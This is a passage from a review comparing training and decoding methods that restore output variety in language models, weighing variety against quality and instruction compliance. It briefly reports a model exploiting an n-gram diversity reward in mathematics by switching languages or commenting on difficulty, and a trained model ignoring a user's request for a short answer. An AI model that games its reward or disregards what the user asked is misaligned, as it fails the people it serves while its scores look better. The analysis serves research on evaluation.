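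The second test asked for exactly five words that could be used in a story with a given title. The reward model did not penalize answers with the wrong number of words, so Lanchantin and colleagues set the score of such answers to zero in the evaluation. With a cutoff of 30%, the average score rose 39.6% above the starting model's, and the number of different words rose 13.6%. A rise in compliance from 70% to 98% would produce that gain in score even if the choice of words did not improve, and the combined score cannot be used to separate better compliance from better word choice.

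An unmodified Llama 3.1 8B then turned each list of words into a one-paragraph story. Stories based on the new method's lists used 15% more distinct words than stories based on DPO's lists, but scored about 2% lower. The same model wrote both sets of stories, so the extra variety came from the more varied instructions it was given.

### Rewarding answers that differ from the rest

In ordinary RL, a model that gives the same good answer every time loses nothing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, change that with a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, a classifier decides which of them are equivalent, and each answer i receives

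reward = quality of i × share of the other answers that differ from i

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 2/3 of its quality score. The other two jokes keep their full score. A bug joke with a quality of 0.9 would earn 0.6, less than a unique joke with a quality of 0.7. If all four jokes were equivalent, every reward would be zero.

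On NoveltyBench, Llama 3.3 70B gave 2.95 different answers out of ten before DARLING training and 4.26 after it. Standard RL with GRPO lowered the figure to 2.31. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests with GPT-4o as judge, rose from 44.6% to 73.3% with GRPO and 80.4% with DARLING. For Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING mainly prevented a loss of variety. The model went from 5.28 different answers to 5.49 with DARLING, but fell to 2.08 with GRPO.

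Much of that protection came from a second change, which was to stop dividing each group's rewards by their spread. GRPO normally includes this step, which makes a trivial difference in reward between two answers count as much as a large one. With the step left in, the 8B model trained on the new reward gave only 3.35 different answers. Removing the step from ordinary GRPO hardly helped, so the model needed both changes.

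The gains may be somewhat smaller than they look. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels that NoveltyBench's own classifier learned from, so their training rewarded something close to what the benchmark measures. When they replaced the classifier with a count of unique four-word sequences, the model often exploited the reward in mathematics by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

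Li and colleagues do not report a compliance score, and one of their examples suggests why it would be useful. A user who wants to buy a leather wallet asks for one shop to try first and says there is no need to explain the whole thought process. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. The trained model names Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a list of reasons. Three shops are more useful than one to somebody who asks repeatedly, but the trained model no longer gives the short answer the user wanted. Li and colleagues count the different reasons for choosing Bellroy as a gain in variety.

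### Keeping the base model's range during fine-tuning

Other methods try to prevent the loss during SFT. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, argue that SFT teaches two things at once: how to write a response with a given content, which is the purpose of the training, and which content to choose, which the model learns from a much narrower set of examples than in pretraining. If z stands for the content, x for the prompt and y for the response, the aim is

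p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z), summed over z

where R is the spread of content learned in pretraining and Q is the way of responding learned in SFT.

To keep the two apart, Springer and colleagues put a short annotation before each pretraining document. For a passage from a novel, the annotation lists the topic (family relationships), the action (a departure) and the characters' names. The SFT examples have annotations too, but in that stage the model is trained to predict only the responses. Given a prompt, the finished model first writes its own annotation, which serves as a plan, and then a response that fits it.

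A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained in this way closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and one with ordinary SFT. The stories all began "Once upon a time", and a judge model labelled each one's setting, genre and six other features. With ordinary SFT, variety fell as the number of training examples grew. In the survey experiments of Skobelev and colleagues, more data brought models closer to human variety, but their examples came from thousands of people, so adding examples can help or harm depending on how varied they are.

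Compliance could suffer at the planning step, because SFT here teaches the model to carry out a plan but not to choose one that fits the instruction. If asked for an ending in which Jan is self-conscious, the model must rely on pretraining to produce a suitable annotation. Conditions on format are probably safer, because they concern the response rather than the plan. The method also requires annotated pretraining data, so a developer cannot simply apply it to an existing model.

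Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and keep the data the same. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing the probability of each example's next token towards 100%. Their version, TOFU, calculates the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the next token has 90% and its only rival has 10%, sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 turns these into about 99% and 1%. The loss is then already close to zero, so training changes little and the rival's actual probability stays near 10%. TOFU also gives more weight to tokens that the model finds unlikely, so that it learns the rarer patterns in the examples.

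TOFU was compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on six models, using short prompts with constraints. Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied text, was between 36 and 47 after SFT and between 16 and 24 with TOFU. Scores from a language-model judge were 0.1 to 0.3 points lower out of 5 with TOFU. The judge rated coherence, consistency and fluency, but not whether the outputs met the constraints.

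*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) introduces another sense of following a prompt, in-context steerability, which is a model's ability to use information in the prompt to move its answers towards a new distribution. For example, if the prompt contains six endings by a writer who always disappoints the hero, a steerable model should write a seventh that also disappoints the hero. The paper finds that current post-training can reduce this ability, even though it makes models better at tasks with one right answer. Post-training can also make models cover fewer of the valid answers and match a target distribution less closely. The proposed training improves all three, and the paper describes it as the first method to match target distributions better than pretrained models do.

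A model can get better at following explicit requests while getting worse at picking up a pattern from examples, or the reverse. Even if a method improves steerability from examples, compliance with stated conditions still needs to be tested separately.

### Borrowing from the base model

Decoding methods leave both models as they are and combine them while writing. Conformative decoding, which Peeperkorn and colleagues proposed after tracing most of the loss to DPO, starts from the assistant's probabilities. It discards unlikely tokens using top-p and then scores each remaining token w by

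score(w) = γ × log p_assistant(w) + (1 − γ) × log p_base(w)

With γ at 0.5, both models have equal weight. If "laughed" is nine times as likely as "blushed" under the assistant and equally likely under the base model, it becomes three times as likely when the two are combined. The base model cannot bring back a word that the assistant has excluded, which protects quality but limits the gain in variety. When Peeperkorn and colleagues mixed the probabilities before discarding tokens, the stories were more varied but often poor.

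Variety within each story idea rose significantly but modestly in four of the five models. In the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, variety of wording fell. Quality, measured as the share of generated stories that lay close to human ones in an embedding space, stayed the same or rose slightly. The only instruction was to write a story based on an idea and an opening, so there was little compliance to test.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switch between the models instead of averaging them. The assistant writes the first token, and after each complete word a rule determines which model continues. In the version that worked best, the assistant supplies punctuation and formatting, and elsewhere the base model takes over if its most likely token has a probability below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the base model writes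 more of the text. The output can end only when the end marker is the assistant's most likely next token.

Four people compared this method's outputs with those of Llama 3 8B's assistant alone. On NoveltyBench prompts, they found the method's outputs more varied in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the assistant's. A reward model had scored the two sets almost equally, at 5.85 and 5.93.

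Most of the improvement came from involving a base model at all, rather than from the choice of switching rule. Wang and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its curve of variety against quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. For variety of meaning on NoveltyBench, the assistant alone scored 0.128, switching at random scored 0.409, and the best rule scored 0.452, though random switching did worse on some individual measures.

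Results for stories were weaker. When the models continued film synopses, the area for variety of meaning was 0.174, compared with 0.194 for an earlier way of combining the two models. *CreativeInstruct* later tested the same method on that dataset with four pairs of models. In two pairs, the method's stories were less varied by embedding distance than the assistant's own.

Wang and colleagues used IFEval to measure compliance. At equal accuracy, their method gave more varied answers than the assistant did at any temperature they tried. This is evidence of a better trade-off, but it doesn't show that compliance stays at the assistant's normal level when the threshold is set for high variety. One of their examples suggests that it may not. The prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. Not counting the line that introduces the story, the output has five sentences at thresholds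 of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, four at 0.6, three at 0.9, and four when the base model writes alone. Wang and colleagues describe early stopping as a known failure at high thresholds and suggest restarting when an output is too short.

Running two models together also took more than twice as long per answer as running the assistant alone, and about twice the memory.

### Training one model to do the work of two

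CreativeInstruct removes the need for the second model. Its developers used Wang and colleagues' switching method to write 12,000 responses to 4,000 general writing prompts, and put markers around the passages that came from the base model. They then fine-tuned the assistant on these responses. The trained model inserts the markers itself, so it learns where to write more freely.

To see whether the plots varied, *CreativeInstruct* turns each story into a graph. The nodes are characters, places and events, and the links record who did what and in which order. Names become neutral labels such as "Character1", so changing Lily to Sarah makes no difference. The distance between two stories A and B is

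distance = fewest edits that turn graph A into graph B / size of the larger graph

where an edit adds, removes or relabels a node or a link, and size is the number of nodes and links. A paraphrase has a distance of 0. In the paper's examples, changing "He closed the gate" to "He locked the gate" gives 0.10, and swapping the dog and the cat in "The dog chased the cat" gives 0.25.

A language model estimates these distances in one step, without writing out the graphs. On 50 stories, its average estimate was close to the average from a program that counted edits exactly. The paper also ranked four kinds of change by how much they should matter, from an identical copy to an entirely different story. The graph measure correlated with that ranking at 0.889, compared with 0.852 for the best embedding distance. This is a small advantage on pairs that differ this much, and the test did not include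 the harder case of two good endings to one story.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average plot distance rose from 0.366 to 0.545, or 49%. The paper reports a 63% gain, but that figure matches the rise in the model's Vendi score. Plot distance rose less in the other four models, and only slightly in the largest. Human raters found the trained Llama's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more varied in 57.4%. With 50 prompts, 57.4% is too close to half to rule out chance.

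A reward model trained on people's judgements of writing gave four of the five trained models higher scores than the original assistants. But relevance, the quality score closest to compliance, fell in all five, for example from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5 for Llama and from 4.91 to 4.31 for Qwen2.5 32B. Human ratings did not resolve this conflict because the raters disagreed about quality more often than chance would predict.

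### Variety, quality and compliance compared

The table compares each method with the assistant it started from, except for TOFU and the annotation method, which it compares with ordinary SFT. The measures differ too much to rank the gains by size.

| Method | Variety | Quality | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare winners (Llama 3.1 8B, JSON task) | Different values: 24% → 54% | Reward model: 0.141 → 0.141 | Valid JSON: 46% → 99.8% |
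| Joint reward, DARLING (Llama 3.3 70B) | Different answers out of 10: 2.95 → 4.26 | AlpacaEval win rate: 45% → 80% | Not reported |
| Annotations (2.5B model) | About 85% of the gap to the base model closed | Better balance with variety than SFT | None of its four benchmarks tests it |
| TOFU (Llama 3.1 8B, constrained prompts) | Self-BLEU: 44.5 → 20.9 | Judge: 4.2 → 4.0 out of 5 | Not reported |
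| *CreativeInstruct* (Llama 3.1 8B) | Plot distance: 0.366 → 0.545 | Writing: 5.93 → 6.65 out of 10; relevance: 3.99 → 3.39 out of 5 | Not reported |
| Conformative decoding (five models) | Higher in four | Closeness to human stories kept or slightly improved | Not reported |
| Base-aligned collaboration (Llama 3 8B) | More varied in 79% of human comparisons | Human rating: 2.83 → 4.04 out of 5 | IFEval: more variety at equal accuracy |

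Only the first row shows both variety and measured compliance increasing, and it covers just one prompt and one format. Ordinary DPO reached the same compliance on that task, so the rare winners explain the gain in variety but not the valid JSON. The last row is broader because IFEval tests many kinds of condition, but it shows a better trade-off between variety and compliance rather than a gain in both. No row covers conditions on what happens in a story.

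### Why a quality score cannot replace a compliance score

A general quality score rewards many things besides doing what the user asked. In the five-word task, the reward model gave the maximum score to lists of the wrong length. The trained model's longer answers about wallets went against the intent of the request, yet the same training raised its win rate. Four of the five models in *CreativeInstruct* wrote better by one measure but strayed further from the prompt by another.

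This matters more for methods that aim at variety than for most others, because failures to follow the instruction can raise a variety score. If the quality score doesn't detect them, both scores go up.

A language model also produced the relevance scores that fell in all five models, so a language model asked a more specific question can detect what a general quality score misses. Developers could also sample sixteen answers to each IFEval prompt, 8,656 in all, which would be enough to report both compliance and the variety of the compliant answers from the same sample.
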